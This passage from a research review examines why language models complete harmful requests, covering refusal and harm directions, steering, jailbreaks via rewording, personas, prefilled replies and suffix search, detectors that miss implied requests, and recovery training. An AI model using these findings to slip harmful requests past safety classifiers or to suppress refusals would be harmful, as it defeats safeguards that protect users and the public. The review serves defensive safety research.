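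The first result fits the competing objectives view well. The researchers chose the termination neurons for their link to punctuation, yet strengthening them produced refusals, which suggests that the models may refuse once the sentence can end. The failure at a factor of 4 weakens this evidence, since ending a sentence early doesn't always lead to a refusal. A developer using the method would also have to find a safe strength for each model.

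The continuation neurons are harder to interpret because the two instructions differ in whether they mention harm as well as in sentence length. The comparison may therefore have picked out neurons that affect refusal in general. A test on XSTest, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts, is consistent with this. Strengthening these neurons made the model answer more of the harmless prompts and refuse fewer of the harmful ones, as a higher threshold for refusing would. Weakening them to a quarter of their normal activity increased refusals of harmful prompts and only slightly reduced the number of harmless ones the model answered.

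Kim and colleagues also don't compare these neurons with random ones, and they acknowledge that their study can't establish precise causal mechanisms. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), the attention heads that best predicted a model's choice didn't consistently affect it more than random heads did. Neurons that track punctuation may likewise have little control over where a sentence ends.

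### A cause that doesn't involve finishing a sentence

Some harmful completions that seem to come from continuation pressure may happen because the prompt lacks a cue that normally triggers a refusal. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann et al., 2026) reworded 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, most of them complete questions or statements. It tested 16 models and counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts drew a harmful answer. For every model, the most effective form had a higher success rate than the command, by between 15 and 71 percentage points.

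They then found a feature in Gemma-2 2B that is active on commands. When they strengthened it on harmful prompts in the other forms, the model refused every one it had previously answered. Random features at the same strength changed only 18% of these answers to refusals. Weakening the feature on commands made the model stop refusing 23% of the time, but it gave harmful help in only 8% of cases. Refusal therefore depends partly on whether a prompt is phrased as a command and partly on its content.

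Klerings and colleagues found that three public datasets for turning base models into chat models consist largely of commands. Using more varied training examples cut the highest attack success rate from 85% to 8%, which is causal evidence for the coverage view. An unfinished sentence might fail to trigger a refusal for the same reason, even if the pull to finish it is weak. But a missing cue can't easily explain why Haiku refused at the start of the next sentence, when the user had added nothing to the prompt.

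### A test that would separate the explanations

Apart from Haiku, the models in these internal experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and several are old. Newer models often reason before they reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that in such models the decision to refuse forms partly during that reasoning, before the reply contains a sentence to finish. Continuation pressure may matter less for them, unless a similar pull affects the reasoning.

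A better experiment would use harmless text to choose which components to weaken. Researchers could look for heads and neurons whose removal makes a model break off ordinary unfinished sentences, such as the one about red wine on a tablecloth. They could then weaken those components, test the model on harmful fragments and on complete harmful questions, and let every reply finish. If continuation pressure holds refusals back, weakening the components should make refusals come earlier on the fragments and change little on the complete questions. If the model never learned to refuse fragments, it should break off the harmful sentence and write something other than a refusal.

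## Whether models recognise the harm they are completing

Weakening a model's tendency to finish a sentence can make it refuse only if it has recognised that the sentence is leading to something harmful. The competing objectives view assumes that models often recognise the harm and continue anyway. The coverage view predicts that models often fail to recognise harm that a prompt only implies, because their safety training included no examples of harm in that form.

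However, some versions of the coverage view are consistent with a model that recognises harm and still answers. The model may recognise harm in almost any wording but have learned to refuse only in familiar ones. Klerings and colleagues similarly found that refusals depend partly on whether the prompt is a command. Researchers therefore have to measure recognition of harm separately from readiness to refuse.

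### How to read harm from a model's activity

One can treat the numbers that a model holds at a given token and layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful and harmless prompts tend to land in different parts of the space, subtracting one group's average point from the other's gives a direction that leads from harmless to harmful:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \text{reading} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

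Here *h* is the model's activity on a new prompt, and the reading is the position of *h* along the direction. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. When they are perpendicular, moving *h* along one doesn't change the reading on the other.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that does a similar job. It learns a weight for each number from labelled examples, adds up the weighted numbers, and converts the total into a probability with the function σ from the earlier formula for preference optimisation:

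$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Both methods pick up whatever separates the two sets of examples. If the harmful prompts are also blunter, the reading may partly measure bluntness. To check whether a direction affects the model's output, researchers add it to the model's activity, a technique called steering. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used steering to make models refuse harmless instructions. But its direction came from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, and since models normally refuse the harmful ones, the direction could represent harm, refusal or both.

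### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at the prompts that models get wrong, either by answering harmful ones or by refusing harmless ones. They sorted prompts into four groups by whether the prompt was harmful and whether the model refused it. Then they read the model's activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template that follows it.

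When the model answered a harmful prompt, its hidden state resembled those for refused harmful prompts at the end of the instruction, but resembled those for answered harmless prompts by the end of the chat template. The signal for harm was therefore strongest just before the user's turn ended, and the signal for refusal appeared on the template markers after it. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2.

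Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell the two apart. They appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless prompt, steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". The unchanged answer is ambiguous, because a refusal can also begin with "No". For a harmful prompt, steering along the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which is more informative because "No" here means that the prompt is safe. The refusal direction evidently makes refusal words more likely even when they contradict a judgement of harm.

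A reader of the blog post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may produce something shallower than a real refusal, and said its name describes the effect of steering with it.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high, as competing objectives would predict. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests hardly changed the harm signal. The researchers used this signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a prompt when the model's activity resembles its activity on harmful prompts. They report that Latent Guard was 75% accurate on persuasive rewordings given to Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta.

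Deng and colleagues used the same question-and-answer test to find out what their safety heads do. The table shows how often each model identified openly harmful requests as harmful when the researchers changed the strength of those heads.

| Model | Heads off | Normal strength | Three times normal | Five times normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.5% | 89.0% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 97.1% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 44.6% |

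In Llama, the safety heads help the model recognise harm. In Qwen, switching them off made the model comply more often, which is what defines a safety head, but had no effect on recognition, so these heads seem to control refusal. The drop at five times normal strength fits this, because a strong push toward refusing would also push the model toward "No". The same kind of attack may therefore succeed in one model by weakening recognition and in another by weakening refusal. However, both the requests and the added question were explicit, and a model that recognises harm when asked may not do so unprompted.

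### Why studies disagree about whether the harm signal survives

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tested 25 kinds of jailbreak on four chat models. In most of the models, the jailbreaks that worked lowered the reading for harm, which suggests that the models had partly failed to recognise it. There was no clear relationship between how far the reading fell and how often the jailbreak succeeded. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, June 2026) reported that safety-related activity survives in the middle layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 even when an attack succeeds. Some attention heads in early layers became less active, but others in later layers stayed active or became more active.

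These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a signal can fall sharply and still be well above its level on harmless prompts. Yin, Han and Li also defined their robust heads as ones that become more active under attack, so their search was very unlikely to return heads that the attacks suppressed. Their better evidence is that switching the robust heads off substantially weakened the activity in the middle layers.

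The choice of models may explain some of the difference. Ball and colleagues used Vicuna, Qwen1.5 and MPT, which were easy to jailbreak, whereas Yin, Han and Li could use only 378 of about 10,000 attack attempts on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3, mostly because the models resisted the rest. Layer depth explains less, because both groups took readings near the middle of their networks. Both also took readings at the end of the instruction marker, where Zhao and colleagues found a signal of refusal rather than harm. To address this problem, Ball and colleagues repeated their analysis with an average over all the tokens. Yin, Han and Li say that they track a refusal direction, so their "harmful features" may be partly features of refusal.

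Whether the harm signal survives seems to depend mostly on the prompt. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of attack at the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the model a persona suppressed refusal but left the harm signal intact. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal, and disguising the request as computer code lowered both the harm signal and refusal. An average over many attacks can therefore show the harm signal falling or surviving, depending on which kinds the researchers include.

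The reworded requests also raised the refusal signal, yet the model answered them. A high reading on the refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal, and inferring an intention to refuse from such a reading requires some caution.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular near the end of the network, so a signal from the middle layers could reflect either one. Other models may differ. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model and found the harm direction nearly perpendicular, at every layer, to the change in activity that accompanies a refusal. The harm signal peaked in the middle layers, while the change toward refusing grew much larger in the late ones. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* also found that earlier activity linked to refusal often persists when an attack suppresses the final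 signal, so later layers evidently don't always turn an earlier signal into a refusal.

Chua and colleagues then took readings while the model wrote its answer. After the persona and rewording attacks, the signals for both harm and refusal were strong again, which resembles Haiku's late recognition of a weapon it had to name for itself. They used the point in the reply where each kind of attack gave its highest reading, which favours a strong result. The finding still suggests that a model can fail to recognise harm in the prompt and then recognise it in its own text.

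### When the prompt stays the same

An attack that changes only the start of the reply tests competing objectives more cleanly, because the model has already processed the prompt. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied replies forced to open as if the model were complying. Across four small models, the average harm probability ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 on prompts they went on to answer, about as high as on prompts they refused.

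The attack cannot change the harm reading, because the model computes it before the altered tokens appear. The more informative result is that the reading was already so high. Under a weaker version of the attack, one model refused 41 of 70 prompts and answered 29. When a refused prompt was compared with an answered one, the refused prompt had the higher harm reading between 63% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Refusal was thus somewhat more likely when the harm signal was stronger, as one would expect if that signal competed with a pull toward continuing.

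Kwon also steered one model along the harm direction during its reply. On prompts not used to find the direction, this restored refusal in 42% of cases, compared with 13% when steering along random directions at the same strength. The harm signal can therefore help cause a refusal, but adding it was not enough in most cases.

Kwon's probe also had limited coverage, with an average reading of 0.97 on harmful prompts from the collection it was trained on but only 0.49 on unsafe prompts with different phrasing. When it was trained on more varied sources, its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 64% on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The model may therefore have recognised the harm in an unfamiliar kind of prompt even when the probe's reading was low.

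### What happens when the harm is only implied

Most of these experiments used requests that name the harmful content, sometimes in disguised form. Rewording attacks are closer to implied requests, but they change many things at once. Kwon briefly tested one model on 24 prompts whose intent it had to infer, and reports the same separation between harm and refusal. That is too few prompts to support a firm conclusion.

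The best evidence on implied requests comes from Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, with the aim implied, stated plainly or stated bluntly. Two AI judges checked that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed a sample. Google's Gemma-4-31B then responded to each version eight times, and Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once.

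| Wording | Requests answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implied | 340 | 52.6% |
| Plain | 71 | 11.0% |
| Blunt | 12 | 1.9% |

The model refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. For 297 of these, two graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful when judged against the original request, so the model wasn't just answering milder questions. Because the requests were complete, a tendency to finish sentences can't explain why the model answered them.

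Karne measured the harm signal in standard deviations above the average for ordinary harmless prompts. For the 344 requests, the signal fell by 3.8 between the blunt version and the one the model answered, and the refusal signal fell too, as the coverage view predicts. But the harm signal didn't vanish. Requests the model answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5, higher than about nine in ten harmless prompts, while those it refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9. A threshold low enough to catch most of the answered requests would also flag many harmless ones.

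The fall may partly reflect less blunt wording rather than weaker recognition of harm. Karne investigated this by steering Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier, along the average difference between implied and blunt wordings. Without steering, the classifier flagged 26% of the implied requests that Gemma answered. When Karne steered it a full step toward bluntness, leaving the text unchanged, it flagged all of them. When the direction came only from harmless requests, it flagged 96%. Qwen3Guard seems to have learned to treat bluntness as a sign of harm, and the harm direction in Gemma may have the same flaw. If so, Gemma may have represented the harmful aim somewhere that the direction doesn't measure.

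This also limits Latent Guard, which looked robust in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. A detector that relies on the model's own signal for harm tends to miss the same harmful prompts as the model. Karne's version of Latent Guard, set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, caught 66% of the implied requests that Gemma refused but only 24% of those it answered.

Nobody has reported the same measurements for Kim and colleagues' unfinished sentences. Those fragments still contain the words that name the harm, so the signal could well stay high. Competing objectives may therefore better explain why models complete the fragments, while failed recognition explains why they answer complete questions that only imply a harmful aim.

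### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

When a model reasons before it answers, researchers can check its reasoning, as well as the prompt, for signs that it will refuse. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse, then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

In several models that often gave harmful answers, the refusal score rose as the model read and reasoned, levelled off, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Before falling, the score levelled off at about the same height as in better-protected models of the same family. The drop occurred at the fixed markers that end the reasoning. Two safer models, Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop at these markers.

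The probe may have measured something other than an intention to refuse at some points in the reasoning. Its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harmful topics. It would then give high scores while the model reasoned about such a topic, even if the model didn't intend to refuse. The probe was also trained on the final token of each example, so it might not work as well in the middle of the reasoning.

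Yin, Leong and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the models' behaviour. A small number of attention heads lowered the refusal score at the drop, and switching off 3% of the heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Something near the end of the reasoning seems to hold refusals back in these models. Because the sentence has already ended by then, it isn't the tendency to finish a sentence.

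The researchers then used the drop to choose training examples. From 40,000 safety examples, they picked the 700 with the largest gap between the score during reasoning and the score at the end. Training on these cut the attack success rate for direct harmful requests from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in another. Training on the full set cut the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%, so under 2% of the data gave most of the benefit. This fits the idea that the models could already recognise harm and mainly had to learn to act on it. The researchers tested general ability but not over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from a lower threshold for refusing. They also didn't test implied requests, where a model might never form an intention to refuse.

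### Training a model to state the intent

If a model misses what a prompt implies, it might help to have the model state the implied request before answering, because models refuse stated requests more reliably than implied ones. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to do this with only 100 harmful examples.

Each harmful training example paired a disguised request with its plain version. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, received both and generated an explanation of how the disguised request led to the plain one, followed by a safe reply. The target model received only the disguised request and learned to produce the explanation and the reply. For each harmful example, Yeo and colleagues added five harmless ones, which also included a statement of intent. They didn't label any intent as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could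 have caused the model to refuse a harmless request.

They compared this with ordinary safety tuning, in which the model learns to give safe replies without explaining the intent, and with simply prompting the model to analyse the intent. The table gives attack success rates for two automated attacks, one that rewords requests and one that searches for an effective prompt.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Safety tuning | Prompted to state intent | Trained to state intent |
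|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewording | 88% | 98% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Search | 90% | 92% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewording | 99% | 100% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search | 99% | 94% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Rewording | 98% | 96% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Search | 63% | 48% | 48% | 0% |

The success rates count only replies that scored 10 out of 10 for harm, so they leave out less serious failures. For Qwen under the search attack, the average harm score was still 7.5 after intent training. Ordinary safety tuning is also a somewhat unfair comparison, because its examples contained no disguised requests. The improvement could come partly from showing the model such requests, whether or not it explains them.

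On 250 harmless questions from XSTest, intent training reduced over-refusal in Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, whereas ordinary safety tuning increased it substantially. Intent training had little effect on most tests of general ability, though Llama lost 4.8 percentage points on one set of science questions.

Training Llama to state intent protected it only when the training included harmful examples, and about 60 of them gave most of the benefit. In another test, the researchers gave untrained models the intents that the trained ones had written for successful attacks. GPT-4.1 mini then refused nearly all of these attacks, which suggests that it had mainly failed to recognise the intent. Qwen improved much less, so stating the harmful intent was apparently not enough to make it refuse.

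These were disguised requests, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on unfinished sentences. It might, either because writing out the intent makes the harm explicit or because it puts several sentences between the fragment and its natural ending, which should make the model less likely to finish it. A good result would therefore not show that the model had failed to recognise the harm before.

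### Teaching a classifier to judge intent

A separate classifier can also learn to state the intent before deciding whether a prompt is harmful. *Paved with True Intents* used people instead of a larger model to write the intents. It selected prompts from an existing safety dataset to which a set of classifiers gave a harm probability between 35% and 65%. For each one, annotators wrote a sentence describing what the user wanted and rated its harmfulness on a four-point scale, producing 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. Their ratings, reduced to safe or harmful, matched the original dataset's labels for only 72% of the prompts.

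The researchers used these annotations to train classifiers in four ways. They trained them to copy the annotated intent and label, to prefer the annotators' intent over mistaken ones, and to imitate reasoning written by a larger model, and they also used reinforcement learning. They measured F1, which combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts it catches, and averaged it over five public test sets.

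| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no training | 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying intents and labels | 0.792 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B, the best existing safety classifier tested | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preferring correct intents | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.4, no training | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward for the correct label | 0.818 |
| Gemma-3-12B, imitating reasoning | 0.822 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward for the correct label and intent | 0.836 |

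The most useful comparison is between the two reinforcement learning runs. Both models wrote an intent before the label, but only one was rewarded for getting the intent right, and that reward added 0.018. Most of the gain over the untrained model therefore doesn't depend on it. The figure for preferring correct intents also overstates typical performance, because it comes from the best of ten training runs as judged on separate data, and the average run scored 0.795.

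Rewarding the correct intent raised F1 on XSTest from 0.904 to 0.958. The study doesn't report false alarms separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from fewer mistakes on harmless prompts. In six cases, a classifier trained only to copy annotations described the user's goal in nearly the same words as the best classifier but wrongly called the prompt harmful. A model can therefore identify an innocent intent and still label the prompt harmful because of an alarming word.

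Karne trained Qwen3Guard on matched wordings instead of stated intents. This comes close to the fair test of coverage described earlier, in which harmful and harmless prompts share the same forms. Each version of the classifier had a threshold that flagged 1% of a large set of ordinary harmless prompts.

| Training data | Implied requests caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest harmless prompts flagged |
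|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

When trained only on harmful examples, the classifier learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Adding harmless examples worded the same way mostly fixed this, but the classifier still flagged too many harmless prompts containing violent words. Adding harmless requests with such words, along with a penalty for changing the original scores on harmless prompts, cut those false alarms to 4.8%. The classifier still caught 87.6% of the implied requests that Gemma had answered and that it hadn't seen in training.

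Karne also tried a common remedy for over-refusal, training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. When the training data combined these prompts with the harmful requests in their original wording, the classifier caught only 3.5% of the implied requests. Most of the added prompts were indirect, so the classifier apparently learned that indirect prompts are safe.

These results support the coverage view for classifiers, which only have to label text. A chat model also has to write the refusal, and Kim and colleagues had much less success training one on unfinished sentences.

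### An experiment that could settle the question

Karne took readings at single tokens and used complete requests, so a decisive experiment would need to cover more tokens and include unfinished requests. Researchers could write each harmful request as a direct question, a complete question that only implies its aim, and an unfinished sentence. They would also need harmless requests in the same three forms, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting bluntness or missing punctuation. They could train separate probes for harm and refusal on some forms, test them on the others, and then read both signals at every token of the prompt and the full reply.

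The most informative readings would be those just before the model writes the implied content.

| Harm signal | Refusal signal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model didn't recognise what the prompt implied |
| High | Low | It recognised the harm but hadn't learned to refuse in this form |
| High | High | The pull to continue outweighed the refusal |

Measuring the harm signal at every token would also show when the model recognises the harm. If the signal rises only after the model has written the restricted word, training on prompts alone may not help, because recognition comes too late, and the model would have to learn to stop partway through. If the signal is already high at the end of an unfinished sentence, the researchers could compare fragments with equal harm readings to see whether the model still completes those with a stronger pull to continue more often.

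Because probes can mislead, the researchers should also manipulate the harm signal directly. They could raise it on each implied request, but only to the level it reaches on the stated version. This should restore most refusals if the model had failed to recognise the harm, but few if it had recognised the harm and continued anyway.

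## Whether refusal can be trained to interrupt an answer already under way

Some models seem to detect harm only after they have begun to write it, while others detect it earlier but finish the sentence anyway. Both kinds would do less damage if they could stop partway, but ordinary safety training almost never teaches them to do so. If the tendency to continue prevents refusals, training a model to stop in the middle of a harmful answer should make it safer, and several groups have tried this.

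### Refusals in the first few tokens

The main evidence for shallow safety alignment comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which opened with one of two stock refusals 96.1% of the time. They then gave the same requests to the base model and started its reply with a few words of refusal. This reduced the base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording of the refusal.

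A base model can therefore already continue a refusal, so safety training only has to make it start one. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a similar result for a base model that refused 56.3% of unsafe XSTest prompts without any help. When its reply began with an apology, only seven replies failed to refuse, and none of those was harmful.

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models to find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut. They fed both models the same harmful answer and calculated the KL divergence between the models' next-token probabilities at each position. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was large at the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is a few tokens long, the chat model predicts the rest much as the base model would.

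Such a model can look safe in ordinary tests. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest, given that token. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.9 in the base model, so it gives the answer 45% of the time. If training lowers the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the answer appears less than once in a thousand tries. But if an attack or an unlucky random choice makes the model start with that token, it still finishes the answer 90% of the time.

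An unfinished sentence might have the same effect, because a stock refusal is not a natural continuation of it. The comparison is loose, though, because the user writes the unfinished sentence, whereas Qi and colleagues put harmful text in the model's own reply.

The researchers also tested how much the first tokens of an answer matter. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they strongly limited how far the same fine-tuning could change the first five tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%. This is good evidence that most of the model's refusal behaviour depends on those tokens.

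They attribute the shallowness to both supervised training and reinforcement learning. People who write training examples don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so supervised training never covers that case. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one.

### Why a confident model learns little

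Lyu and colleagues think there is a deeper reason, which would apply even to the tokens that training covers. They start from autoregressive consistency. Under their strict definition, for any ε > 0, the base model gives the true next token a probability above 1 − ε once the reply is long enough. They assume this holds for both refusals and harmful answers.

The argument then relies on a property of the softmax, the function that turns a model's logits into probabilities. If *z* is the logit of the correct next token and *p* is its probability, then

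$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

The second expression gives how strongly next-token training pushes on the correct token's logit. The strength depends on how surprising the token was.

| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

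A token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 gets one fiftieth of the training signal that it would get at 0.5. In a refusal of a harmful request, the first word might have a low probability. If the later words have probabilities near 0.99, nearly all the learning happens at the start.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this that covers every logit at once. They collect the derivatives of all the probabilities in a matrix and show that its size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below √(2ε), or about 0.14 when ε is 0.01. Their theorem extends the result from one training step to many. The first step hardly changes the predictions for later tokens, so those predictions stay nearly certain and the next step hardly changes them either. The trained model therefore differs from the base model mainly in its first few tokens.

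### Near-certainty and the measured probabilities

The proof requires near-certainty about the next token, which the measurements don't show. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability two Llama base models assigned to each next token. The average rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They say this supports a "soft" version of the assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would work equally well.

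That is a reasonable argument that a model tends to continue as it began, but it doesn't fix the proof. With an ε of 0.5, the limit √(2ε) is 1, which every possible set of probabilities satisfies. The table gives a similar result. If later tokens have an average probability of 0.5, the average push on them is 0.5, and the push on any token is at most 1. Each opening token would then get at most about twice the average push on a later token, and there are far more later tokens.

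This calculation covers only the correct token's logit, and early tokens could matter more for reasons it leaves out. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so the effects of those words on the parameters add up across examples, while the effects of later, more varied words may partly cancel. Much of what the model still has to learn about later tokens may also be how to choose between equivalent phrasings, which has little to do with whether to refuse. Both are plausible, but they are separate arguments from the theorem.

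The theorem also requires a learning rate small enough to restrict how far the parameters move in total, so part of the conclusion is assumed from the start. It covers only supervised training and direct preference optimisation, so reinforcement learning on the model's own replies needs another explanation, such as the one from Qi and colleagues.

Preference training can also affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of it suppressed the tokens of harmful answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO. The ratio was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens, where average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

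Qi and colleagues' simpler explanation may be enough for supervised training. However much the model learned from the later tokens of a refusal, it would learn only how to continue a refusal.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples of how to abandon a harmful answer partway through. Their method, recovery training, trains a model to refuse after it has been given a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer. The refusal often interrupts a sentence, and the researchers acknowledge that the resulting text isn't coherent, so the method trains the model directly against continuation pressure.

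The training data included 256 harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came at once, and half the time it came after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The data also included harmless instructions with the original model's own answers, so that the trained model would keep its usual behaviour. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4, when its reply started with harmful text.

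| Harmful tokens at the start of the reply | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training also increased the difference from the base model at later tokens, as intended, and it helped against attacks that don't write any of the reply. One such attack searches for text to add to the request, and its success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Another samples replies under many settings until one is harmful, and its rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. If sampling often produces a harmful opening by chance, training the model to recover from such openings should help.

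These results alone don't show that the interruptions made the model safer, because any further training on refusals might have done the same. Lyu and colleagues tested this by training copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same requests and refusals, varying only where the refusal began. One copy learned to refuse from the start, and another learned to refuse after beginning a harmful answer.

The researchers trained a third copy of the model to recover from harmful text at varied positions, including after it had begun to refuse. For each training example, they compared 32 positions and chose the one where the current model was most likely to continue the harmful answer rather than refuse. They trained the model to return to its refusal from that point.

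They tested all three on replies that began with harmful text and on replies in which harmful text followed part of a refusal. The table gives attack success rates for the shortest and longest harmful passages.

| Training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Later, 25 tokens | Later, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
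| Recovery from varied positions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on more ordinary refusals was not enough. Most of the effect came from where the refusal appeared in the training examples, as one would expect if continuation pressure had been suppressing refusals.

The coverage view predicts the same thing, however, since the earlier training included no refusals in the middle of an answer. The results for harmful text that comes later fit that view fairly well, because recovery carried over only partly to new positions. A model trained to recover only from harmful openings did much better on these cases than one trained on ordinary refusals, but much worse than one trained on such cases directly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern, although for Gemma, training with varied positions did worse than ordinary recovery training when the harmful text came first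 (13.8% to 29.2%, against 7.1% to 22.6%).

It is also unclear which part of the third method matters, varying the position or picking the hardest one, because Lyu and colleagues report no run that picks positions at random.

### What counts as an interruption

Lyu and colleagues let each model write 50 more tokens and counted the attack as successful if none of a set of refusal phrases appeared. A model that wrote nonsense or changed the subject would therefore count as unsafe, and one that apologised and then continued the harmful answer would count as safe. Counting refusal phrases badly misjudged the translation attack described earlier. The gaps in the table are too large to dismiss for this reason, but the exact figures are unreliable. Using a judge, Qi and colleagues measured attack success rates of only 42% to 57% for harmful openings on the untreated version of nearly the same model.

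The scoring allows a rough estimate of how strongly a model tends to continue an answer it has begun. After ordinary refusal training, about 80% of replies went 50 tokens without a refusal. If the chance of starting one were the same at every token, it would be about 0.4%, or one in 220. A model's next word can therefore be quite uncertain, as the measured probabilities suggest, while a switch to refusal remains very unlikely.

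But the chance of starting a refusal rises once a harmful sentence is over, as the tests on Haiku and other chat models showed. The theory doesn't account for this variation between tokens.

Models may also have more of the information they need to refuse partway through an answer than their behaviour suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn into an answer already under way, the model's internal activity at that marker separates harmful answers from harmless ones. The separation improves as the answer gets longer. The last ordinary token of the answer gives a much weaker signal. This fits the finding by Zhao, Huang and colleagues that a signal for refusal appears on the template markers after the user's message. Perhaps models learn to choose between answering and refusing mainly at the start of a turn, and recovery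 training teaches them to do it at other points.

### The incomplete-learning account

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also trace shallow alignment to weak learning at later tokens, but they explain that weakness differently. They argue that the training signal for a later token becomes diluted as it passes through a longer chain of dependencies. They add that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive corrections from many positions.

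The second point is sound. The first is doubtful for these models, because the error at any position travels back through the same number of layers. Their evidence also concerns output probabilities, not the size of the training signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the chat model and the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. This confirms what Qi and colleagues saw but doesn't explain it.

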